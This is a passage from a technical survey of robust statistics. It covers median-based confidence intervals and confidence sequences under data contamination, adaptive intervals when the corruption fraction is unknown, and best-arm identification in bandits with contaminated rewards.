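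At ε = 0.4 the divisor is 0.21, which makes the interval more than three times as long as it would be with the usual scaling. The divisor tends to zero as ε approaches one half, because an adversary who can make half of the samples identical can reduce the MAD to zero. Against the replacement adversary, the divisor is Φ⁻¹(3/4 − ε/2), which is 0.52 at ε = 0.1.

The MAD is a median of distances from the centre, so its accuracy depends on how much probability lies about one MAD away. Altschuler and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds for the MAD under a condition on this probability. The bounds cover many distributions but are loose for the Gaussian. With 1 per cent random contamination, they allow a bias of about 0.14σ in the MAD, while the worst case in large samples is 0.008σ.

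For other distributions, the factor 1/0.674 = 1.48 is wrong. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution, for example, is only 1.15 times its MAD. The bound B · MAD · (ε/2 + t)/(1 − ε) does not use σ, but it needs B, which Altschuler and colleagues consider hard or even impossible to estimate in practice. B is known if the shape of the distribution is known, even when its location and scale are not. Otherwise the statistician has to assume a value for B.

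## Confidence intervals when the corruption fraction is known and when it is not

If the median is within 0.26 of the true mean with probability 95 per cent, then the interval from 0.26 below the median to 0.26 above it contains the true mean with the same probability. Every error bound for the median gives a confidence interval in this way. We need to know the corruption fraction ε to compute the interval's margin, though not to compute the median itself.

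### A known fraction or a known upper bound

Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give a simple 95 per cent interval for σ = 1, with half-width

√(2.1π) (1.36/√n + ε).

Here 1.36/√n is the sampling term t = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) at δ = 0.05. The factor √(2.1π) is 2.57, slightly more than the 2.51 that converts a small change in level into a change in a Gaussian quantile near the centre. The extra 2.5 per cent allows for the curvature of the quantile function, but only when 1/√n + ε is small enough. Comparison with the exact quantiles shows that 1.36/√n + ε ≤ 0.15 is sufficient.

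With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this sum is 0.143 and the half-width is 0.37, compared with 0.26 from the direct count. The simple interval is wider mainly because it also allows for corruption that depends on a sample's true value. Its length is of order 1/√n + ε. No valid interval can have a smaller order, because its midpoint would then be an estimator with error of smaller order than the minimax rate.

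An upper bound ε_max on the corruption fraction can replace ε. A source that corrupts 2 per cent of its samples can be treated as one that corrupts 5 per cent, with some of the corrupted values drawn from the true distribution, so the interval for 5 per cent is valid for every smaller fraction. However, the interval does not get shorter when the data are cleaner. With a million samples and ε_max = 0.05, the half-width is 0.070 even if every sample is clean, whereas a statistician who knew they were clean could use 0.0034.

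### Intervals that hold at every sample size

These intervals assume that the statistician fixes n in advance. Recomputing the interval after each new sample, and stopping when it looks convincing, gives it many chances to miss the true mean. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a sequence of intervals, one for each n, that with probability at least 1 − δ all contain the true mean, so the guarantee holds whenever the statistician stops.

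The simplest construction gives sample size n a failure probability of δ/(n(n + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ over all n, and the only change to the margin from the direct count is that t becomes √(log(2n(n + 1)/δ)/(2n)). At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the half-width rises from 0.26 to 0.41 for 1,000 samples, from 0.18 to 0.23 for 10,000 and from 0.15 to 0.17 for 100,000. The bias stays at 0.14, and the extra width from continuous monitoring shrinks to zero as n grows.

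Adding up failure probabilities makes the intervals wider than necessary, because if the interval at n = 1,000 misses, the one at n = 1,001 probably will too. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) constructs confidence sequences for any quantile whose lengths shrink like √(log log n/n), the fastest possible rate. If the false values in corrupted data all come from one distribution, the true mean lies between the (1 − ε)/2- and (1 + ε)/2-quantiles of the observed distribution, so confidence sequences for these two quantiles give one for the mean.

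Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, drop the Gaussian assumption and require only a known upper bound σ² on the variance. For each candidate mean m they keep a running score, which starts at 1. Each observation X multiplies the score by

e^(ψ(λ(X − m))) / (1 + λ²σ²/2 + 1.5ε),

where λ is a constant and ψ is an increasing function that levels off at −log 2 and log 2. The numerator therefore always lies between 1/2 and 2, however extreme the observation, and corrupting a fraction ε can raise its average by at most 1.5ε. The denominator allows for exactly that, so if m is the true mean, the score has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then says that the probability of the score ever exceeding 2/δ is at most δ/2. A second score, with the sign of ψ reversed, guards against errors in the other direction. The interval at any time consists of all candidates for which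 neither score is above 2/δ.

With λ = √ε/(2σ) and enough samples, the interval's length is at most 28σ√ε with high probability, and no method can guarantee less than σ√ε for this class of distributions. Wang and Ramdas calculate that an interval derived from Lugosi and Mendelson's theorem on the trimmed mean would be at least 136σ√ε long, because the theorem's loose constants enter the interval itself. The constant 28 is used only in the analysis, so the actual interval can be much shorter than the bound. For clean Gaussian data and ε = 0.1, the length settles at about 1.9σ, while the bound is 8.9σ. A length of 1.9σ is still about seven times the 0.28σ of the median interval, which can use the fact that the true distribution is Gaussian.

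The samples may have different corrupted distributions, and the corruption of each one may depend on earlier samples. However, Wang and Ramdas do not define a sequential version of the replacement adversary. That adversary alters the dataset only after it is complete, and a stream of data is never complete.

### Why the data do not reveal ε

In a dataset that looks perfectly Gaussian, 10 per cent of the values may be false ones drawn from the same Gaussian. No test could find them, so the corruption fraction ε cannot be estimated from the data. Getting ε wrong would do no harm in this example, but in other cases the same ambiguity can hide a true mean that differs from the apparent one.

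*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose 90 per cent of a long series of results are 0 and 10 per cent are 1. They could be clean tosses of a coin with success probability 0.1, or tosses of a coin that always gives 0, with a tenth of the results changed to 1. A statistician who cannot exclude either explanation needs an interval that contains both 0 and 0.1, so its length is at least 0.1 however many tosses there are.

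Gaussian data are a little more informative. If the true mean is r > 0 and 5 per cent of the samples are corrupted, the observed density is at least 0.95φ(x − r) everywhere. Far enough to the right, this is higher than φ(x), the density of clean data with mean 0. Clean data with mean 0 would therefore have fewer samples in the upper tail than the corrupted data, but samples there are rare, so telling the two apart takes an enormous dataset.

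### The cost of not knowing ε

Luo and Gao determine how short an adaptive interval can be when σ is known and ε is known only to be at most 0.05. The best length is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

For clean data the second term is zero, but the first remains. At n = one million, 1/√n is 0.001 and 1/√(log n) is 0.27. Halving 1/√n takes four million samples, while halving 1/√(log n) takes 10²⁴. The interval shrinks this slowly even when no samples are corrupted, because it has to be valid in case some are.

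Their interval combines limits from many quantiles. For example, a Gaussian sample with mean μ and standard deviation 1 is below μ − 1 with probability 15.9 per cent. Random contamination overwrites at most a twentieth of these low samples, so whatever the false values are, we expect at least 15.1 per cent of the observations to be below μ − 1. In a large dataset, the 4.55 per cent quantile is therefore below μ − 1, and adding 1 to it gives a lower limit for μ.

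The general version uses a threshold s of 1.6 or more, which is 2 in this example:

1. Find the observed quantile at level 2(1 − Φ(s)).
2. Add s − 2/s to obtain a lower limit for μ.
3. Obtain an upper limit in the same way from the quantile at level 1 − 2(1 − Φ(s)), subtracting s − 2/s.
4. Repeat this for every s up to Φ⁻¹(1 − t), and keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

The limits are valid because moving a threshold inwards from s to s − 2/s multiplies the Gaussian tail probability by about seven, which more than offsets the factor of 2 in the level, the lost twentieth and the sampling error. All the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the tightest pair also holds with at least that probability.

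The interval is shorter when the data are cleaner because false values can pull the lower limit down only if enough of them fall in the lower tail. Let ε be the actual corruption fraction, and let s satisfy 1 − Φ(s) = ε + t. True samples contribute at most 1 − Φ(s) to the share of observations below μ − s, false ones at most ε, and chance at most t, for a total of at most 2(1 − Φ(s)). The quantile at this level is therefore no lower than μ − s, and the lower limit is no lower than μ − 2/s. Together with the matching bound on the upper limit, this gives a total length of at most 4/s. The statistician does not need to know s, since step 4 finds a pair of limits at least as good. Because s grows like √(2 log(1/(ε + t))), the length has the order in the theorem.

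### What the theorem means for real sample sizes

With a million clean samples and δ = 0.05, the largest permitted s is 3.0. The adaptive interval then has a guaranteed length of at most 1.33, and in practice is about 0.90 long. The conservative interval it is meant to improve on, the plain median interval with ε_max = 0.05, has a length of 0.14. The adaptive interval is more than six times as long, and would be the shorter of the two only with more than 10¹⁷⁰ samples.

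The cause is the constants, which Luo and Gao chose to keep the proof short. The same idea works much better with exact probabilities. For a candidate mean m, the expected share of observations above m + s is at least 0.95(1 − Φ(s)) for every s. We reject m if the observed share falls short of this by more than t for some s, and we apply the same test to the lower tail. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which extends Hoeffding's bound to all thresholds at once, ensures that the accepted candidates include μ with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million clean samples, this interval is about 0.074 long, roughly half the length of the conservative one, but for 1,000 samples it is hardly any shorter.

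Luo and Gao also give the best possible order for smaller upper bounds:

1/√n + ε_max/√(log(nε_max² + e)) + ε_max/√(log(ε_max/ε + e)).

The conservative interval has width of order 1/√n + ε_max, and an adaptive interval can be narrower by at most a factor of the square root of a logarithm. Once there are many samples, halving ε_max roughly halves the width of both intervals, so better evidence about the source of the data helps more than a more sophisticated interval. Not knowing ε exactly does not increase the order of the width if ε_max is of order 1/√n, or if ε is known to within a factor of two.

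### Why no adaptive interval can be much shorter

The lower bound comes from two explanations of the same clean-looking data. In the first, the samples are clean and have mean 0. In the second, the true mean is r, and an adversary has corrupted 5 per cent of the samples to make the data look like the first case. This imitation fails only in the upper tail, so Luo and Gao cut off the Gaussian with mean r at a point so high that a dataset of size n will probably contain no true sample beyond it. Below that point, the adversary can choose corrupted samples that exactly make up the difference between the two distributions.

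If the cut is c standard deviations above r, this works as long as

rc + r²/2 ≤ log(Φ(c)/0.95).

The right-hand side is about 0.051, so r can be about 0.051/c. For a million samples we can take c = 5.2, which a true sample exceeds with probability one in ten million. Then r is 0.0099, and the dataset distributions under the two explanations differ by less than 0.1 in total variation distance.

By symmetry, the mean could also be −0.0099. A valid 95 per cent interval must therefore contain both values in at least 71 per cent of clean datasets, and in those datasets it is at least 0.02 long. The textbook interval around the mean of a million clean samples is 0.0039 long. With a trillion samples, it would be a thousand times shorter, but r would fall only to 0.0070.

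If a fraction ε of the data really is corrupted, the corrupted samples can also hide the mismatch in the tail. The cut then only has to be at a point that a true sample exceeds with probability of order ε, which produces the term 1/√(log(1/ε)).

### When cleaner data do not help at all

The adaptive interval relies on the fact that random contamination cannot empty the tail of a Gaussian, which no longer holds if an adversary can also remove samples. With a budget of 5 per cent, such an adversary can turn a Gaussian with mean 0.125 into one with mean exactly 0. Any valid interval must therefore usually contain both −0.125 and 0.125, even with unlimited clean data centred on 0. The conservative median interval against this adversary has a half-width of Φ⁻¹(0.55) = 0.126, so an adaptive interval could hardly be shorter.

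Not knowing σ has a similar effect. The density of a slightly narrower Gaussian, scaled by the fraction of clean samples, can lie below that of a wider one everywhere, and corrupted samples can make up the difference. For example, clean data with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 can have the same distribution as data with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.975 in which 5 per cent of the samples are corrupted. Luo and Gao prove that when σ is unknown, the best adaptive interval has length of order σ, however large n is, even if σ is known to within a factor of two. Substituting an estimate of σ based on the median absolute deviation into the adaptive formula does not give a valid interval, even though the estimate's error is much smaller than the interval's length.

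The shape of the true distribution also matters. Shifting the Laplace density e^(−|x|)/2 by r changes it by at most a factor of e^r at any point. Clean Laplace data can therefore look exactly like corrupted data from a Laplace distribution shifted by up to log(1/0.95) = 0.051. The conservative half-width is 0.054, again almost the best possible. For several distribution shapes, the table gives the best possible order of the half-width when ε_max is a small constant, and the value of that order for a million clean samples, ignoring constant factors.

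| Shape of the true distribution | Best adaptive length for clean data | At n = one million |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t or Laplace | constant | 1 |
| Gaussian | (log n)^(−1/2) | 0.27 |
| Density proportional to e^(−x⁴) | (log n)^(−3/4) | 0.14 |
| Density proportional to e^(−1/(1 − x²)) on (−1, 1) | (log n)^(−2) | 0.005 |
| Average of three uniform variables | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
| Uniform | n^(−1) | 0.000001 |

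With corruption, 1/log n becomes 1/log n + 1/log(1/ε) in the logarithmic rows, and 1/n becomes 1/n + ε in the last two. Lighter tails make a shift harder to hide, and a shift in a uniform distribution is visible at its endpoints. If ε is known, all these distributions except the uniform allow an interval of order 1/√n + ε. The tails hardly affect the median's error when there is little corruption, but they determine whether a statistician who does not know ε can do better than assuming the worst case.

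### Without an upper bound below one half

Wang and Ramdas left open whether robust intervals require knowledge of ε. Agrawal and colleagues show that they require at least an upper bound on ε strictly below one half. Their proof turns a confidence sequence into a sequential test of whether the mean is below some threshold. The expected number of samples for this test is at least log(1/δ) divided by a measure of how different the distributions remain after corruption. This measure is zero at ε = 1/2, because an even mixture of two distributions is the same whichever is the true one. If ε may be arbitrarily close to one half, no finite number of samples is enough in the worst case.

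This is compatible with Luo and Gao's theorem, which assumes an upper bound of 0.05 on the corruption fraction. They raise this bound to 0.49 by using larger constants and intersecting the resulting interval with a conservative interval around the median.

Also, the impossibility result rules out only a guarantee on the interval's length that holds for every ε below one half. An interval can still be short for clean data while always remaining valid. For example, the range from the smallest to the largest of 1,000 observations contains μ with probability 98.7 per cent even under 99 per cent random contamination, because there is almost certainly a true sample on each side of μ. False values can make this range arbitrarily long, but for clean data it is only about 6.5 standard deviations. With larger constants, Luo and Gao's quantile limits also remain valid for every ε up to 0.99, and for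 nearly clean data the length of their interval still shrinks like 1/√(log n). At one half, the length can no longer be controlled under heavy corruption. To restore control, Luo and Gao replace the interval with a union of a bounded number of short intervals, one of which contains the mean.

### Proportions and networks

Cho and colleagues extend the theory to observations that each count the successes in m trials with success probability p. If ε is known, the best length is of order

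√(p(1 − p)/m) (1/√n + ε) + (1/m)(1/n + ε).

When ε is unknown and p is well away from 0 and 1, it becomes

(1/√m)(1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))) + 1/m.

The first part is the Gaussian rate, because a count of many trials is nearly Gaussian. The 1/m term remains for any n and reflects the coin example, where m = 1.

The interval can be much shorter when p is near 0 or 1, because contamination cannot explain a long run of zeros if p is substantial. If 1,000 single tosses all give 0 and ε is below one half, the interval from 0 to 0.015 is valid with 95 per cent confidence. In general, when ε is unknown, the length is at most of order min(p, 1 − p) + (1/m)(1/n + ε).

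In a closely related problem, confidence intervals cannot adapt to an unknown ε. Each pair of nodes in a random network is linked with probability p, and an adversary controls all the links of a fraction ε of the nodes. Point estimation of p is about as hard as in the binomial problem with m = n. But Cho and colleagues prove that a valid interval cannot get shorter as ε goes to zero. If it did, it could be used to detect hidden communities in networks where earlier work had proved them undetectable.

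### Regression without a cost

In some problems the statistician loses nothing by not knowing ε. Suppose first that the false values are distributed symmetrically about the true mean μ. Then half of all observations are expected on each side of μ whatever ε is, so the interval between the quantiles at levels 1/2 − t and 1/2 + t is a valid confidence interval for μ. For 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05, it runs from about the 457th to the 543rd observation in sorted order.

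*Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) uses the fact that regression can create this symmetry. In the model y = βx + z, x is Gaussian with mean 0, and the noise z may be corrupted arbitrarily but independently of x. Dividing by x gives y/x = β + z/x. Because x is symmetric around 0 and independent of z, z/x is also symmetric around 0, even if all the corrupted values of z are enormous and positive. The symmetric interval applied to the ratios y/x therefore covers β.

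Dividing does not work with several explanatory variables, so Xie and colleagues first remove the influence of the other variables and then accept every β for which a smoothed count of positive and negative residuals, weighted by x, is nearly balanced. The interval's length is of order 1/((1 − ε)√n), the best possible even for known ε. At 50 per cent corruption it is about twice as long as for clean data, and it still shrinks to zero as n grows. Their theorem requires n(1 − ε)⁴ to be much larger than the square of the number of explanatory variables, and the values of x to be clean. If an adversary corrupts x and y together, an error of order ε is again unavoidable.

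### Shifted means

Under mean-shift contamination, where false samples have the wrong mean but the usual Gaussian noise, point estimates can converge to the truth. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, find that intervals can too, but more slowly. With known σ, the best adaptive length is of order

σ(n^(−1/4) + √ε/√(max(1, log(enε²)))).

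For clean data, the confidence interval has width n^(−1/4) when the corruption fraction ε is unknown, compared with the n^(−1/2) possible when ε is known. At a million samples, these widths are 0.032 and 0.001.

The exponent comes from the difficulty of detecting a small change in variance. Suppose 95 per cent of the samples have mean a and the other 5 per cent have mean −19a. The overall mean is 0, as for clean data centred on 0, and the main difference is that the variance is larger by 19a². At a = 0.01 this increase is 0.0019, while the sample variance of a million observations has a standard error of 0.0014. This standard error shrinks as 1/√n, so the difference is detectable only if a² is at least of order 1/√n, which means a must be at least of order n^(−1/4).

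If σ is also unknown, a slightly larger variance is no longer evidence of corruption, and Wang and colleagues prove that no adaptive interval can be shorter than order σn^(−1/8). At a million samples, σn^(−1/8) is about 0.18σ. If ε_max is above 1/3, the minimum length shrinks even more slowly with n.

When σ is known, the algorithm tests candidate means one by one. For each, it removes the noise by deconvolution, subtracts the contribution of the true samples and checks whether the remainder could be the Fourier transform of a probability distribution. Shorter intervals are possible when the false samples are merely shifted, but an interval that is also valid for arbitrary false values cannot achieve that length. The statistician therefore has to decide in advance whether to assume that the false samples are only shifted.

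### Many dimensions

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, study Gaussian samples with d independent coordinates of unit variance, again with ε known only to be at most 0.05. The smallest possible diameter of an adaptive confidence set is of order

1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)),

compared with √(d/n) + ε when ε is known. For 100 dimensions and a million clean samples, these expressions are 0.33 and 0.01. The optimal set applies the one-dimensional limits in every direction and keeps the points that satisfy all of them, which is infeasible to compute when d is large.

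They also give evidence that the difficulty is inherent. To reach a diameter of order 1/√m, statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, need either exponentially many averages or an accuracy of about d^(−m), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Obtaining that accuracy takes a number of samples that grows like d raised to a power proportional to m. An algorithm with matching complexity starts from a robust estimate and searches for weights on the observations that make their moments up to order m agree with those of a Gaussian centred at that estimate. The diameter it achieves has an extra term of order 1/√m. Point estimates in high dimensions reach the optimal error in polynomial time without knowledge of ε, so both the statistical and the computational difficulty come from having to state how large the error might be.

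## Finding the best option from contaminated rewards

Confidence intervals are often used to choose between several options. For example, a laboratory may want to find the best of five compounds in as few tests as possible. In a bandit problem, each option is an arm with an unknown reward distribution, and each pull of an arm returns one reward. In best arm identification, an algorithm decides which arm to pull next and when to stop, and must then name the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. Algorithms that meet this requirement are compared only by the number of pulls they use.

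With clean rewards, the cost depends on how far the other arms fall short. If the mean of arm i is Δᵢ below the best one, the number of pulls needed is of order

Σ (1/Δᵢ²) log(1/δ),

summed over all arms except the best, a benchmark that *Best-Arm Identification with Noisy Actuation* (2026) takes from earlier work. Halving a gap quadruples the number of pulls needed to rule that arm out.

### The highest true median

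Altschuler and colleagues introduced the contaminated version of this problem. Each pull returns a false reward with probability ε, and the false values may vary across arms and pulls. In their main example, a researcher surveys academics to learn whether statistics, mathematics or computer science departments pay best, but some respondents hide their salaries or convert currencies wrongly.

The goal is to find the arm whose true reward distribution has the highest median. This may not be the arm with the highest observed median, because contamination can raise an arm's observed median above its true one. Altschuler and colleagues chose the median because arbitrary false values make the mean impossible to estimate, and some of the distributions they allow have no mean.

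When rewards are contaminated, most still come from a fixed distribution, so an algorithm can eventually rule out arms that are clearly worse. If the adversary controlled every reward, the algorithm could never discard any arm, as *Best of both worlds* (2026, first presented in 2018) points out.

### Successive elimination with medians

The main algorithm adapts a method for clean rewards that Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour published in 2006. In round r, it does the following:

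1. Pull every surviving arm once.
2. Compute the median of all the rewards so far from each surviving arm.
3. Drop every arm whose median is more than 2αᵣ below the highest one.
4. Stop if only one arm is left, and otherwise start the next round.

Here αᵣ is the sampling error allowed after r pulls, which shrinks like √(log(1/δᵣ)/r). As in a confidence sequence, the algorithm divides δ among all the medians it computes. With k arms, each median in round r gets a failure probability of

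δᵣ = 6δ/(π²kr²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these probabilities add up to δ over all arms and rounds. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's estimated median is within U + αᵣ of its true median in every round, where U is that arm's unavoidable bias.

The bounds for corrupted medians hold only above a minimum sample size, which rises as δᵣ falls. The full version of the algorithm therefore starts with a batch of pulls from each arm and takes some extra pulls in later rounds.

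The elimination rule includes only the sampling error, αᵣ. The bias enters through the assumption that p₁ − U₁ > pᵢ + Uᵢ, where p₁ and U₁ are the best arm's true median and bias, and pᵢ and Uᵢ are those of another arm. The best arm's observed median is at least p₁ − U₁ − αᵣ, and the other arm's is at most pᵢ + Uᵢ + αᵣ. The other arm's lead is therefore always less than 2αᵣ, so the algorithm never drops the best arm.

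The data cannot confirm this assumption. If it is false, the algorithm may return the wrong arm without warning. A more cautious rule would drop an arm only when its median is more than 2(U + αᵣ) below the leader's. This rule never drops the best arm, however small the gap. But when all arms have the same bias U, the adversary can stop the rule from ever dropping a worse arm unless that arm's true gap exceeds 4U. The original rule only requires a gap above 2U.

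### The effective gap

The effective gap of arm i is what remains of its gap after subtracting both biases:

Δ̃ᵢ = (p₁ − U₁) − (pᵢ + Uᵢ) = Δᵢ − U₁ − Uᵢ.

In round r, the observed medians of the best arm and arm i differ by at least Δ̃ᵢ − 2αᵣ. Once αᵣ is below Δ̃ᵢ/4, this difference exceeds 2αᵣ and the algorithm drops arm i. Solving for r and adding up over the arms gives a total number of pulls of order

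Σ (1/Δ̃ᵢ²) log(k/(δΔ̃ᵢ)),

apart from the pulls needed to reach the minimum sample size. The formula is the same for every adversary, because a stronger adversary only increases the biases.

Altschuler and colleagues also prove that for any set of small effective gaps and ε below 1/15, there are problems on which every algorithm needs at least order Σ (1/Δ̃ᵢ²) log(1/δ) pulls. They take a clean problem known to be hard and treat its rewards as contaminated, with the best arm's true median U₁ higher than it appears and every other arm's Uᵢ lower. The effective gaps then equal the gaps in the clean problem. An algorithm that solves the contaminated problem also solves the clean one from the same rewards, so it needs at least as many pulls as the clean problem requires.

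The effective gap describes the worst case. If two Gaussian arms have the same variance and their false values come from the same distribution, contamination cannot reverse the order of their medians at any ε below one half.

### Two Gaussian arms

Suppose two arms have Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 1 and means 0.25 and −0.25, so the gap is 0.5. Under random contamination, each median can be off by b(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), and the effective gap is 0.5 − 2b(ε). It reaches zero at

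ε = 1 − 1/(2Φ(0.25)) = 0.165.

At this fraction, the adversary can make both arms' observed rewards follow the same distribution, with the density g from the proof that the median's bias is unavoidable. No algorithm can do better than random guessing, however many rewards it collects. If the adversary can choose which rewards to replace, the arms become indistinguishable at ε = Φ(0.25) − 1/2 = 0.099.

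To see how the number of pulls grows as ε approaches these limits, suppose we pull each arm n times and choose the one with the higher median. The choice is correct if the better arm's median stays above 0 and the other's stays below 0. By the direct count, each condition fails with probability at most e^(−2nt²), where t is (1 − ε)Φ(0.25) − 1/2 for random contamination and Φ(0.25) − 1/2 − ε for chosen samples. So n = log(2/δ)/(2t²) pulls of each arm are enough to choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. The table gives this number for δ = 0.05.

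| ε | Effective gap, random samples | Pulls per arm, random samples | Pulls per arm, chosen samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 190 | 190 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 390 | 778 |
| 0.08 | 0.28 | 715 | 5,271 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1,223 | impossible |
| 0.15 | 0.054 | 23,300 | impossible |
| 0.16 | 0.018 | 217,000 | impossible |
| 0.17 | negative | impossible | impossible |

Under random contamination, the first 5 per cent of corruption roughly doubles the number of pulls needed, and going from 15 to 16 per cent multiplies it by nine. The number of pulls stays between about 47/Δ² and 70/Δ², where Δ is the effective gap, as the theory predicts.

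This calculation assumes that we know the gap in advance. Successive elimination works without that knowledge, but it needs more samples because it checks the medians after every round. At ε = 0.1, with αᵣ taken from the direct count, it must finish within about 34,000 rounds if all the medians stay within their margins. It typically finishes much earlier. If the contamination is as harmful as possible, the observed medians differ by about 0.22 and the algorithm stops after roughly 7,500 rounds. If the rewards are clean, the medians differ by about 0.5 and it stops after roughly 1,300.

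At ε = 0.2, the adversary can move the better arm's median to −0.07 and the worse arm's to 0.07. Successive elimination then selects the worse arm, and more data makes this error more likely.

### Comparisons through intermediaries

Several algorithms for clean rewards need fewer pulls than successive elimination. One of them, Median Elimination, pulls all surviving arms, keeps the better half and repeats. The median in its name is the median of the arms' estimated values, which the original algorithm computes using means. To find an arm within α of the best, sampling all k arms equally takes order k log(k/δ)/α² pulls, while Median Elimination takes order k log(1/δ)/α² (*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, 2026). With 1,000 arms and δ = 0.05, equal sampling takes 3.3 times as many pulls, ignoring constants.

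Median Elimination saves pulls because it is allowed to drop the best arm as long as a nearly equal one survives. The best remaining arm may be slightly worse after each round, but the permitted losses shrink fast enough to total at most α. This argument relies on gaps being additive, so that if B is 0.01 worse than A and C is 0.01 worse than B, then C is 0.02 worse than A.

Effective gaps do not add up in this way. Take three Gaussian arms A, B and C with true medians 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and let ε = 0.1, so that contamination can hide any difference below 0.28. The effective gaps are then −0.03 for A against B and for B against C, but 0.22 for A against C. If a knockout tournament compares A with B first, the adversary can make B win, and then make C beat B. The tournament ends with C, whose median is 0.5 below A's, even though a direct comparison of A with C would have been reliable.

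More pulls shrink the sampling error of each comparison but not the 0.28, so the losses in the proof no longer add up to a small total. Altschuler and colleagues find the same problem in two other fast methods, Exponential-Gap Elimination and PRISM. To be safe, an algorithm has to remove all the clearly worse arms before it risks losing the best one. Successive elimination meets this condition because it never drops the best arm when the effective gaps are positive.

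The obstacle invalidates the existing proofs, but a faster algorithm may still work. Altschuler and colleagues leave open whether the extra logarithm in their upper bound is necessary. One approach they suggest requires confidence sequences for the median that shrink at the fastest possible rate. Howard and Ramdas give such sequences for independent samples from a single distribution, but the adversary here may change the distribution from pull to pull.

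### Beyond the highest median

The arm with the highest median may still often give poor rewards. Altschuler and colleagues therefore also estimate the median absolute deviation from the same rewards, and derive a level that a new true reward from the chosen arm will exceed with a given probability. Suppose the chosen arm's true rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, so that 80 per cent of them exceed 0.2. If the observed median and deviation match the true ones in a large sample, the formula guarantees a level of about 0.16 for the same probability at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1 the level is negative, so it gives no information about rewards already known to lie between 0 and 1.

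For rewards that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a treatment cures a patient, the median is the wrong target because it is 0 for every treatment that fails more often than it works. In *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) look for the option with the highest mean instead. They allow any sub-Gaussian rewards with a known scale σ, but only random contamination.

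Both algorithms use a trimmed mean, whose bias can be of order σε√log(1/ε). The effective gap is defined as before, but with this larger bias in place of the median's. One algorithm is successive elimination. The other compares the current leader with the arm whose confidence interval overlaps the leader's most, and pulls whichever has the wider interval. It stops when the intervals no longer overlap. Because effective gaps are not additive, its analysis also requires every arm to have at least √t pulls by time t, and covers only the limit where δ goes to zero.

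The paper trims too few rewards. It discards a share ε/2 at each end, but the false values may all be at the same end. If a tenth of the rewards are false and all equal 1,000, trimming 5 per cent from the top leaves half of them in, making the average about 56 too high. The proof assumes that trimming removes every extreme value, which does not hold here. Trimming somewhat more than ε at each end keeps the bias at the stated order, with different constants.

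The bound on the number of pulls also includes a term of (8/ε²) log(1/δ) for each arm, which grows as the data become cleaner. At δ = 0.05, this is about 2,400 pulls per arm for ε = 0.1 but 240,000 for ε = 0.01, even if the arms are easy to tell apart. The term arises because the algorithm needs enough rewards to trim a tiny share reliably. Since ε only has to be an upper bound, someone with nearly clean data can assume a larger value, which reduces the number of pulls but allows more bias.

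Mukherjee and colleagues tested their algorithms on four Gaussian arms with means 2.5, 2.3, 2 and 0.6 and 10 per cent contamination. Successive elimination needed slightly fewer pulls with medians than with trimmed means, which they attribute to the median's smaller bias on Gaussian data. The overlap-based algorithm needed the fewest pulls, both in this test and on two real datasets, one of cartoon caption contest ratings and one of compounds that inhibit certain proteins. However, it used narrower confidence intervals than its theorem supports, and successive elimination did better when the theorem's intervals were used.

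### Other kinds of unreliable feedback

In the fixed-budget version of the problem, the number of pulls is set in advance and the algorithm tries to minimize the probability of error. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2020), in *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking*, study this version with a limit on the average amount of corruption per step. When that limit is below a threshold, their algorithm finds the best arm with probability tending to 1 as the budget grows, without knowing the amount of corruption. With enough corruption, no algorithm can do this. They also show that randomization is essential by giving an attack that makes a deterministic version of their algorithm fail with high probability.

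More recent papers study other obstacles to finding the best arm. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) considers historical data that may come from different distributions than the new rewards. The aim is to save pulls when the old data are useful and to lose little when they are misleading. In *Best-Arm Identification with Noisy Actuation*, the rewards are uncorrupted, but the command that selects an arm passes through a noisy channel. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (2025) seeks the arm with the highest quantile when the algorithm receives only one bit per reward. None of the three papers considers an adversary who replaces individual rewards.

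### Several objectives at once

Often no single option is best on every objective. For example, one drug may be more effective and another safer. The Pareto set contains every arm that no other arm matches or beats on all objectives. *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* (2025) gives an algorithm for finding this set when the rewards are Gaussian, and Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, add minimum requirements on the objectives. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) applies the idea to comparing language models.

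Bozgan and Tekin (2022), in *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback*, estimate each arm's median on each objective. Their algorithm applies the cautious elimination rule with an allowance for D, the largest possible bias of a median. It drops an arm only if, on every objective, the arm's median plus D and its sampling margin is no higher than another arm's median minus D and that arm's own margin. The elimination step therefore never removes a member of the Pareto set, which avoids the problem with intermediaries.

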